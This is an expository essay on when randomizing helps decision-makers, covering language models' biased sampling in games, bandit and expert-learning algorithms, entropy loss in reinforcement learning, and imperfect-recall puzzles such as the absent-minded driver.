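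Much of the problem comes from the later stages of training, which turn a predictor of text into an assistant. In one family of models whose developers published every stage, Jang and colleagues found that the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Gu and colleagues saw a similar change in the probabilities that models assign. When asked for a random digit, an assistant version of Qwen3 put 97% of its probability on two digits, while the version without this training put no more than 14% on any digit. The earlier models also sample poorly, but they are less extreme. The proof against randomizing suggests a reason. If training rewards each answer separately and one answer scores best, training pushes the model towards always giving that answer.

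Reasoning before answering can also keep a model from randomizing. The model draws hundreds of random tokens as it reasons, but these mostly change the wording. If every wording leads to the same argument, the final answer is nearly certain before the model gives it. In Foster's task, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 answers after reasoning. Its immediate answers didn't match the stated probabilities either, because it favoured whichever letter the prompt gave a probability for, even when that probability was 1%.

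### Higher temperatures and past choices

With two options, raising the temperature can only move a model's probabilities towards one half. That helps if the correct probability lies between the current one and one half, and harms otherwise. Foster varied the temperature for the three downloadable models without reasoning. In matching pennies with k = 8, the Column player should choose Left 12.5% of the time. Gemma 4 chose it 28% of the time at temperature 0.25 and 32% at 1.5, which is further from the correct rate. In the task with stated odds, Qwen3.8's average error fell from 17.6 points at temperature 0.25 to 9.1 at temperature 1, then rose slightly at 1.25. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any temperature that still gave usable replies.

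Other experiments also show that temperature gives only crude control over the distribution of a model's answers. Changing it made no visible difference to the step that Yang and Zhang found. Gu and colleagues raised it as high as 10 without getting a correct distribution, and the models began to garble their answers. A moderate temperature did help on UnpredictaBench, where Nemotron-3 Super passed about 5% of the text and code problems at 0.1 and about 40% at 1.2, but most of its samples still failed.

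A model that can see its earlier choices might try to correct its own frequencies. Foster tested this with runs of ten decisions under the same stated odds. When the odds were even, five of the six models chose each letter close to half the time, but they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99% of the time. An opponent who always bet on a switch would be right at least four times in five. All 48 of Gemma 4's runs contained exactly five of each letter, whereas ten fair coin flips split evenly about a quarter of the time. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs, compared with about 12 for independent draws. Because Gemma 4 was filling a quota, an opponent who counted its earlier choices could predict the last ones in a run.

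Models show the same habit when asked for several answers in one reply. Yang and Zhang found that the first answer still followed the step and later answers compensated for it, so the average was nearly right but the individual answers stayed predictable.

A model's choices can follow these regular patterns even when it plays each action with the right frequency. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves, with the history in view and a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, drifted towards one side of the coin. The three larger models stayed close to half heads and half tails by alternating. Under greedy decoding, both copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step, so the player who wanted a match won all 50 rounds,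 even though each player chose heads exactly half the time. Greedy decoding always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so it cannot carry out a mixed strategy. In twelve other games with only a mixed equilibrium, where the actions had the neutral names Circle and Square, none of the four models came near equilibrium, with or without sampling.

### Choosing the odds

Foster's other experiment left the odds up to the model. It used the version of matching pennies in which Row's top prize is multiplied by k, set to 2, 4 or 8. Each model played both roles, in twelve versions of the prompt. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and never mentioned randomizing.

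Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. With reasoning on and k = 8, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, much like the human players in the original experiment. At k = 2 they chose Top about half the time, but only because the prompts rotated the order of the actions and the models nearly always chose the one listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and the other models did so at least 96% of the time. As Column, Gemini never chose Left at k = 4 or 8, while Nemotron chose it about 47% of the time because it too nearly always chose the first-listed action. Statistical tests rejected equilibrium play for every model in both roles at both values of k.

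The models had often worked out the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of replies, including 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. The models calculated the equilibrium odds correctly in 45 of those 48 replies, then argued for a single action in all 48. Some replies chose the action with the larger equilibrium probability. Others noted that both actions had the same expected payoff and broke the tie by joint earnings. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

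This is the old objection that mixing gains nothing against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. The reasoning is hard to fault for a single game against a stranger, but it fails if the opponent can predict its conclusion. The opponent can do so because the same model given the same prompt usually reaches the same conclusion.

Language models may also play a game differently depending on the story around it. Yang and Zhang described a startup that must choose between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tries to match its choice. The startup earns $10 million from an unmatched luxury product and $15 million from an unmatched affordable one. If the rival only wants to keep those earnings down, the startup should choose luxury 60% of the time. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning was that affordable was tempting, the rival would foresee this, and luxury was therefore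 safe. The reasoning left out the possibility that the rival could foresee the switch to luxury too.

### Supplying the randomness from outside

The most effective remedy is to give the model a random number. Foster offered a tool that returns a number between 0 and 1, with no advice on how to use it. The table gives results with reasoning on, first without the tool and then with it. Errors are in percentage points, and the opponent's gain is a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game.

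| Model | Error with stated odds | Error in the game | Use of the tool at k = 4 and 8 | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% | 25.8 → −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 85% | 23.6 → 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 62% | 15.9 → 6.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 62% | 21.5 → 3.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 94% | 56.2 → 13.7 |
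| Gemma 4 | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 7% | 24.1 → 11.1 |

When the models were told the odds and had the tool, their choices matched those odds, apart from errors about as large as chance alone would produce in samples of this size. They nearly always drew a number with the tool and compared it with the stated probability.

In the game, the results depend on whether a model uses the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, where the actions looked equally good to it, but in only 7% at the higher values of k, where the large prize made Top look better. Nemotron used the tool almost every time and still lost the most, because it used the wrong odds. As Column at k = 8, for example, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. An opponent could still gain about 4 to 14% against four of the six models. For Haiku and Luna the gain was not clearly above zero, but Luna's estimate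 is almost the same as Qwen3.8's and comes from a smaller sample, so Luna may be no harder to exploit than Qwen3.8.

An earlier experiment, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), also separated deciding to randomize from generating random numbers. In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races them one at a time, using each horse once. Against an opponent who picks horses at random, every order of play has the same chance of winning, so picking at random is an equilibrium strategy. Before each race, the system suggested a random horse to each model, which could take or ignore the suggestion. Yang then measured how well a strategy of usually taking the suggestion explained the choices of five models.

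The two weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions. The three stronger ones tended to follow them against each other when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. Against the weaker models, they stopped randomizing and exploited the opponent's habits, which is reasonable against a predictable player. But the stronger models may have randomized only because the prompt named the equilibrium, and each pair of models played just ten tournaments.

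When the right odds are known, Foster advises giving the model both the odds and a random number. A program can also ask the model for its odds and then sample from them. This suits models like GPT-4o, which describe distributions well, but it cannot correct wrong odds. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random seed in the prompt into a draw from a simple distribution, but fail as the conversion becomes more complex.

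Randomness can also enter through the layout of the prompt. When Jang and colleagues simulated survey respondents, they shuffled the answer options and varied the phrasing from call to call, and the error against real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. If a model has a strong habit of taking the first of two actions, a program can make the choice even by tossing a fair coin to decide their order, as long as the opponent can't see the prompt.

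### Training models to sample

Training can also correct the probabilities with which a model chooses each option, but the reward must be designed carefully. A common method of reinforcement learning generates a group of replies to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A match to the target distribution can only be measured across the whole group. If every reply gets the group's score, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

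Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, get around this by scoring each reply according to how rare its answer is in the group. A reply with answer x earns

2 × (target probability of x − share of the other replies that gave x).

Suppose the target for B is 30% but only 10% of the other replies were B. A reply of B then gets a reward of 0.4, while a reply of A, with a target of 70% and a share of 90%, gets −0.4. Training therefore makes B more common until the shares match the targets.

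They trained a small Qwen model for about an hour on one GPU. On most of the distributions used in training, its typical error fell from 0.48 to 0.10, not counting the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance. On five kinds of distribution it had never seen, the error fell only from 0.59 to 0.38, but this was still better than any change of prompt or temperature they tried. Even using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each problem removed just 19% of the error. Training the model directly on the target probabilities fitted the practice problems more closely, but it lowered the model's score by 10 points on a test of general knowledge and by 23 on a test of following instructions. The reward method left both scores almost unchanged.

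*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also reports gains from training that carry over to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, and partly to where models place correct answers in multiple-choice tests. The side effects of training varied between models.

Odds learned in this way hold only at the temperature used in training. A model that has learned to answer A 70% of the time at temperature 1 will answer A about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and always at zero. Arabi and colleagues also told the model which distribution to follow, so their training does not teach it which odds a game requires.

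### When many users deploy the same model

If a model predictably chooses Top, the problem affects every copy of it, not just one player as it would with a person. Foster compared separate replies to the same prompt, as if each came from a different user's agent. With reasoning on and k = 8, two agents playing Row made the same choice 90 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. In equilibrium they would agree half the time. With the random-number tool, agents using Haiku, Luna and Nemotron agreed about half the time, but Gemma 4's agents still agreed 98% of the time.

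An opponent can therefore learn from one agent how to beat another. It may not need to play the first agent, since anyone with access to the model can ask it the same question and record the replies. The opponent needs few observations. To estimate the gains in the table, Foster fitted the opponent's response to half of the replies to each prompt and tested it on the rest. For the commercial models, the opponent learned from only five replies per prompt, yet without the tool it gained 16 to 26%. A single response also works against every user whose agent has the same habit, so those users would all lose at the same time.

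It is uncertain how far this extends in practice. Real users write different prompts and give their agents different information, and Foster did not test whether the habits persist despite those differences or whether live opponents would find them. But the preference for Top held across all twelve versions of the prompt and across prizes from $10 to $1,000, so changing a few words or the stakes is unlikely to protect an agent enough.

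## Exploration and learning

An agent that always takes the option that looks best can do badly even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Icard describes a diner who has found one good dish at a restaurant. Ordering it again is safe, but another dish may be better, and the diner can only find out by risking a worse meal. That risk makes more sense the more visits remain, and none on the last visit.

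Researchers study this trade-off in a model called the *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one of K arms and sees the reward from that arm only. *Regret* is the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best fixed arm in hindsight. If each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, researchers usually replace the rewards with their averages, so that luck drops out:

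R = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)),

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is that of the arm the agent pulled in round t.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, so each pull of B adds 0.1 to the regret. A *greedy* agent tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the better average so far. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A gives nothing on its first pull and B gives 1. A's average is then 0 and B's stays above 0, so the agent never tries A again. This case alone adds about 0.02T to the expected regret over T rounds, or 20,000 over a million rounds.

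### Exploring with and without chance

UCB1, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, avoids this trap without using chance. It pulls every arm once, and then always pulls the arm with the highest value of

x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ),

where x̄ₐ is the arm's average reward so far, nₐ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t is the number of pulls in all. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If A has paid 60 times in 100 pulls and B 5 times in 10, the bonuses are 0.31 and 0.97, so UCB1 pulls B despite its lower average. If B goes on paying half the time, its bonus shrinks, and UCB1 returns to A once it has pulled B nearly 60 times.

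For rewards between 0 and 1, each inferior arm adds at most 8 ln T / Δ plus a small constant to the expected regret, where Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best arm's. In the example, this bound is about 1,106 over a million rounds, while the greedy agent's regret is at least 20,000. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is 737, so the guarantee is useful mainly over long runs. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no method that works across all such problems can keep regret growing more slowly than logarithmically. The agent therefore doesn't need to randomize here, as one would expect from the proof against randomizing.

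Many learners use chance anyway. In *epsilon-greedy*, the simplest method, the agent pulls a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average. If ε stays at 0.1, the agent in the example keeps pulling B in about 5% of rounds, which adds up to a regret of about 5,000 over a million rounds. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, regret can grow only logarithmically, but the right schedule depends on Δ, which the agent doesn't know.

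*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, needs no schedule. For arms that pay 0 or 1, it works as follows:

1. For each arm, describe the unknown chance of a payout by a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, where s and f count the arm's successes and failures so far.
2. Draw one number from each arm's distribution.
3. Pull the arm with the highest number, and update its counts.

The agent pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. If A has paid 6 times in 10 and B once in 2, the agent has a 38% chance of pulling B next. As evidence accumulates, the distributions over the arms' payout rates narrow and the worse arm's share of pulls falls towards zero. Regret grows logarithmically with the number of pulls.

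UCB1 does as well without randomness, but random methods can be simpler. Epsilon-greedy takes a line or two of code, and Thompson sampling can be used on any problem where the agent can sample from its beliefs, even if nobody has worked out a suitable bonus. Randomness also helps when results arrive late. Suppose a clinic must assign 100 patients before it hears how any of them did. UCB1's averages don't change in the meantime, so it gives all 100 the same treatment unless the programmer makes it count pending patients as pulls. With the figures above, Thompson sampling would give about 38 of them treatment B. The same applies to 100 copies of an agent that share their data and act at once, provided that each copy has its own random numbers.

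### When an opponent sets the rewards

UCB1's guarantee fails if the rewards respond to the agent. Suppose a program predicts each day whether a share price will go up or down, and an opponent who controls the price has a copy of the program. If the program is deterministic, the opponent can run it on the price history, see the prediction, and move the price the other way, so the program is wrong every day. This works against any deterministic rule. The opponent doesn't need to watch the program, since it can simulate the program's predictions in advance and write down the whole sequence of prices.

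One "expert" always predicts up and another always predicts down, so exactly one of them is right each day. Over 10,000 days they make 10,000 mistakes between them, so the better expert makes at most 5,000, while the deterministic program makes 10,000.

A learner can do better by giving more weight to experts with better records. A plain majority vote can be wrong every time even when one expert is never wrong, as lecture notes from Princeton University (2013) point out. The weighted majority algorithm halves an expert's weight after each mistake. The worst case for its deterministic form is a round in which slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong answer. The program then makes a mistake, but the total weight falls by only about a quarter, so it learns little. The randomized form errs in that round with a probability of only about one half. With two experts, the better of which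 makes 5,000 mistakes, the deterministic limit is about 12,000 mistakes, more than the number of rounds, and the randomized limit is about 6,900.

That still leaves 1,900 more mistakes than the better expert, because halving is too harsh for experts who are often wrong. *Hedge*, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s, uses a gentler penalty. If expert i has made Lᵢ mistakes so far, Hedge follows that expert with probability

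pᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ).

This is the softmax formula again, with 1/η as the temperature. The guarantee comes from following the total weight W = Σᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ), which starts at n, the number of experts. In a round where Hedge errs with probability q, the rule multiplies W by at most exp(−ηq + η²/8). At the end W is at least exp(−ηm), the weight of the best expert. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

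expected mistakes ≤ m + (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice is η = √(8 ln n / T), which makes the last two terms add up to √(T ln n / 2). For two experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by a little over 2%, and the expected regret is at most 59. This bound holds even if the opponent knows Hedge's code and current odds, but not if it knows the draw before it sets the price, because it can then make every prediction wrong again.

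Hedge needs the random draw only because the program must output either up or down. An investor who can split money between two funds could divide it in the proportions pᵢ and get the same average result without randomness.

In the bandit problem the learner sees only the loss of the arm it chose, so it can't update the others directly. *EXP3* solves this by dividing the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, and estimating the loss of every other arm as 0. If an arm always has a loss of 1 and EXP3 chooses it with probability 1/4, the estimate is 4 in about a quarter of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages about 1. EXP3 then applies Hedge's formula to these estimates. Randomness both hides the next choice and keeps the estimates correct on average. Against an oblivious opponent, one standard version has an expected regret of at most √(2TK ln K), or about 167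 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

### The dispute over weighted majority

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky objects that the better limit depends on an adversary who cannot see the coin. He also argues that randomizing can't help the program learn, as it might in a bandit problem, because the experts' records are the same whatever the program predicts. Finally, he points out that a lower limit on mistakes doesn't make a program better, since one that provably makes at most 1,000 errors may in practice make fewer than one that provably makes at most 100. This last point is sound in general, but it doesn't help the deterministic program in the worst case, because the opponent in the share-price example does force 10,000 errors.

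Yudkowsky's prediction about ordinary data seems to have been right: when a commenter simulated experts with independent errors, the deterministic version did better. Both versions also did far better than their limits. (Another commenter noted with amusement that testing a program on random data is itself a randomized algorithm.)

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson accepted that randomness never helps once the distribution of inputs is fixed, but replied that programmers seldom know the distribution. In his example, a quarter of the bits in an n-bit string are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to say which half. Any deterministic method has some string on which it must look at n/4 + 1 bits. A method that looks at random positions has a one-quarter chance of finding a 1 each time, so it needs about four looks on average, whatever the string. For a million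 bits, the deterministic method needs 250,001 looks in the worst case, while the random method still averages about four. A deterministic method that alternates between the halves does just as well as the random one, but only if the strings it meets are typical.

Yudkowsky answered that planning for the worst case makes little sense unless the environment is hostile, and that any environment too orderly to treat as random has enough structure to be worth exploiting. But bad inputs can also occur without an adversary. Commenters gave the example of quicksort, a sorting method whose simplest form is slowest on lists that are already in order, which are common. *The Power of Noise* adds an engineering argument. If a component works only for a certain distribution of inputs, every program that calls it has to meet that requirement, and nobody can check from a single input whether it has been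 met.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hedge also exploits structure. If one expert has made 200 fewer mistakes than the other, Hedge with the value of η above follows the better one 99% of the time. Its protection against an opponent adds at most 59 mistakes on average over 10,000 rounds, even if no opponent exists. That is a small increase to accept when there is any doubt about the environment, and there is good reason for doubt with spam filters and trading programs, because spammers and other traders adjust to what these programs do.

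### Experiments to learn and experiments to convince

The same disagreement arises in the design of experiments. Icard borrows Kadane and Seidenfeld's (1990) distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. A researcher who only wants to learn whether a job training programme raises earnings can use everything known about the applicants to balance the two groups. If the researcher has a prior, the proof applies, so some deterministic assignment is at least as good as a random one.

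A researcher who must convince a government agency faces something like an opponent. The agency sees the design before it decides, and for any hand-picked assignment it can think of a trait that might explain the result. It may also suspect the researcher of having put the keenest applicants in the programme. Random assignment addresses that suspicion, and Icard notes that even Bayesians have argued for it in such cases. In one argument he cites, from Banerjee and colleagues (2017), the experimenter weighs expected performance under a prior against robustness to a sceptical audience. With a large sample, randomizing provides that robustness and lowers expected performance only slightly.

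### Language-model agents that stop looking

Language models often behave like the greedy agent. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), models delegated arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, matching arms A and B. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. They tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. UCB mostly ended up with the better helper. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same behavior in older models and noted that more rounds can't correct it, because an agent that never tries the best arm gets no evidence that it is best.

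Language models can explore too little even when they know the right method. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models ten buttons and 50 presses. Even the 27-billion-parameter model tried only about 65% of the buttons on average, and about 45% when there were twenty. The researchers then asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Making the agent try every button once at the start helped most and brought the large model close to UCB's performance, so the models could use evidence well enough once they were forced to collect it.

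Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found a similar split in a game where the player samples four buttons to find the biased one. Longer reasoning reduced losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor sampling choices by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than the human players. The best strategy in that game is to always sample the available button most likely to be the biased one. This strategy is deterministic, so adding noise would not have fixed the models' sampling.

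*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), however, suggests that some failures to explore come from a model's prior beliefs about the options. When three arms had meaningless labels, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB1, with roughly 15% of the maximum possible regret. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3's regret rose to between 71 and 90%, while Gemini's rose much less. The test was easy because each arm always paid the same amount, so one try of each was enough.

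Newer models still have this problem. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory in which models had 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant. On their main test, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models used 75 to 94% of the measurements on variants they had already ordered. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% that way and often chose its final variant based on a single reading that was high by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, was closest to a sensible balance. All five chose a worse final variant than a simple scripted rule did. The first three models re-tested less when given a list of untried candidates, but a summary of their own results had little effect, so their difficulty seems to have been coming up with new variants to try. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt, so agents with these might do better.

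*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that some developers raise the temperature as a substitute for Thompson sampling, and warns that results become unstable when rewards are noisy or there are many arms. This is unsurprising because Thompson sampling explores an arm in proportion to the evidence that it might be best, while temperature spreads the choice according to token scores, which need not reflect that evidence.

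Running a model several times independently is a better use of randomness. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had models search for the highest point of a hidden curve, among other tasks. With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached 75% of the score of a baseline that spends most of its queries on randomly scattered points. Splitting the same budget among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. Splitting could not have helped an ideal searcher on these tasks, so the gain came from giving models that commit too early several chances to find a good option.

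### How training uses up randomness

A language model also explores during reinforcement learning, because it can learn only from the replies it produces. Researchers track how varied these replies are by the *entropy* of the next token, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and odds of 99 to 1 give 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

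Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training changes the entropy of a model's token distribution. Training makes a token more likely if it leads to an above-average reward. This lowers entropy if the token was already likely, because the distribution becomes more concentrated, and raises entropy if the token was unlikely. A model that is already fairly good at a task gets most of its rewards from likely tokens, so on balance its entropy falls and it produces fewer of the unusual replies from which it could have learned something new.

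Some of this decline in entropy is simply learning. Petrenko and colleagues note that the ideal final policy is deterministic, which is consistent with the proof against randomizing. But the timing of the decline matters. In their experiments, runs that kept more entropy throughout training reached higher test accuracy, while a drop in the last few steps made little difference. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues that is consistent with these results: performance is b − a·exp(H), where H is entropy and a and b are constants. By this formula, a model loses entropy as it improves, and its performance can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when no entropy is left.

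Long tasks make the loss worse. If success requires three unusual steps in a row, halving the chance of each makes the whole sequence eight times rarer. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, treats a lasting fall in entropy as a failure only when the reward has also stopped rising. Its remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resume training with a stronger reward for entropy. Raising the sampling temperature during training only postpones the fall in entropy, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

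### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Regret bounds assume that a bad choice loses reward only in the round when it is made, but some choices ruin every round that follows. If an agent has 20 commands, one of which wipes a disk with no backup, and it explores with ε = 0.01, the chance of a wipe is 1 in 2,000 per step and 39% over 1,000 steps. Switching to UCB1 would make a wipe certain, because UCB1 tries every command once.

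No exploration rule solves this problem in general. Suppose one of two unmarked doors leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to 0 forever. Any learner that can only find out which is which by opening one risks losing all later reward, and with even odds its expected regret is half the number of rounds. The agent needs information from a source other than its own trials, such as a simulator, a disposable copy of the system or a person who knows what the command does. Until it has that information, the dangerous command should be excluded from exploration. In training, Schmied and colleagues increased exploration with an extra reward for each untried action, which would give an agent trained that way on these 20 commands a bonus for wiping the disk.

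## Randomization in place of memory

UCB1 can choose without randomizing because it records how often it has pulled each arm and the rewards it received. The program that opens a four-number lock by trying the combinations in order also needs to store at least the last combination it entered. If a power cut wipes that memory after every attempt, a deterministic program enters the same combination forever, while one that draws a new combination at random each time still opens the lock eventually. Similarly, Samuels (1968), in *Randomized Rules for the Two-Armed-Bandit with Finite Memory*, found that randomizing improved every rule proposed until then for a bandit player with limited memory.

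### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar plans the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and a driver who passes both spends the night in a motel (1). The exits look alike, and the driver knows that at either one it will be impossible to remember whether there was another before it.

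Only two pure plans are available. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between them earns something in between. But suppose the driver tosses a fresh coin at each exit and continues with probability p. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of the motel is p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25, and the best probability, p = 2/3, gives 4/3 (about 1.33). The proof against randomizing doesn't apply here because it assumes that the payoff is linear in the agent's probabilities. In this case the same probability governs two decisions on one trip, so the payoff includes p squared.

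Kuhn's theorem normally rules this out. An agent with full memory could toss all its coins before it starts and write the results into a plan for every situation it might meet, so its random behaviour is only a mixture of pure plans that it could follow. The driver's behaviour is a mixture of leaving at the first exit (probability 1/3), passing both (4/9), and passing the first but taking the second (2/9). The last plan accounts for two thirds of the average payoff. The driver cannot follow it deliberately, because that requires telling the exits apart, but tossing a new coin at each exit sometimes produces it by luck.

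Not all forgetting makes randomization useful. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a 1957 result by John Isbell that chance strictly helps a lone agent only if it can meet the same situation twice in one run without knowing it. They call this *absentmindedness*. If each situation comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the odds used in that situation when the odds used elsewhere are fixed. The agent can therefore replace those odds with the best single action without lowering its payoff, and repeat this for each situation. For example, an agent that has forgotten its first choice can still follow the plan "left, then left" if it knows it is making the second choice.

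Against an opponent, even this milder forgetting can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle, forgets the choice, and picks again just before the kick. The shot fails unless the two choices match. The kicker has to be unpredictable, but two separate fair coin tosses disagree half the time. Using one toss for both choices would solve the problem, but the kicker would have to remember the result.

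### Planning in the bar, deciding at the exit

The driver's best odds raise a puzzle once the trip begins. A driver who follows them reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so at any exit it seems right to think there is a 3/5 chance that this is the first. If the driver now reconsiders, and can set new odds p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

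(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. The driver has learned nothing that was not already certain in the bar, yet now wants to continue half as often. The only odds that survive this kind of review are to continue with probability 4/9, and a driver who used them from the start would average only 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what happens there. If the odds at the other exit stay at 2/3, exiting now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when exactly the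 same circumstances will come up again. They remain unsure how to resolve the puzzle, though they had called committing to the original odds "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

A designer who fixes the agent's probabilities in advance can ignore this dispute, since 2/3 is the best choice at that stage. The dispute matters for an agent that reasons afresh at each decision, because two defensible ways of reasoning give it different probabilities, and one of them loses money.

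### One bit and a coin

Randomness can also help an agent decide what to remember. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely, and an agent must keep guessing which coin it is watching. Its only memory is its current guess. According to Icard, the best deterministic agent with this much memory guesses 99% until the first tail, then guesses 90% from then on. It is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses and 57% after 200. By 500 it is barely better than chance, because by then even the 99% coin has almost always shown a tail.

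A better machine also switches at a tail, but each later head returns it to its first guess with a probability of about 1 in 30. In the long run it is right about 77% of the time, whichever coin is tossed. The deterministic machine is ahead for roughly the first 60 tosses, so the random return helps only if the agent must keep guessing for longer than that.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the lowest long-run error that a machine with m states can approach. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, their formula simplifies to

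1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)),

where γ measures how far apart the strongest single pieces of evidence for the two hypotheses are. A head is 1.1 times as likely with the 99% coin as with the other, and a tail is 0.1 times as likely, so γ = 1.1/0.1 = 11. The error is then 23% with two states, 8% with three and 3% with four. In general, machines that come close to these limits have to change state at random.

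There is no upper limit on how much memory randomization can replace. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (1971), Hellman and Cover proved that for any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomized machine with two states is almost always right. For example, a machine might have to identify which of two coins is being tossed, when the first lands tails once in a thousand tosses on average and the second once in a billion. A deterministic machine with ten states cannot measure gaps that long between tails, because its states begin to repeat after at most ten heads in a row. A two-state randomized machine can solve the problem without counting. It guesses the first coin whenever it sees a tail, and after each head it has a one-in-a-million chance of switching back to the second. In the long run,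 it is right 99.9% of the time.

For any given problem, however, randomization saves only a limited amount of memory, so it is most valuable to agents with very little. Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that, for each problem, some fixed number of extra bits lets a deterministic rule beat the best randomized one, however much memory the randomized rule has. With the 99% and 90% coins, three extra bits are enough to beat the one-bit machine. A deterministic four-bit program can count the heads since the last tail, stop counting at 15, and guess 99% only when the count is 15. This program is right 83% of the time.

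### Getting the frequency right without keeping a record

At a single stop sign, the driver in Icard's example should stop. A longer version has 35 signs. Skipping one still means an expected fine of 2, but the wear on the car compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in total. The expected costs are as follows.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always skip | 70 in fines alone |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
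| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Stop at exactly 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |

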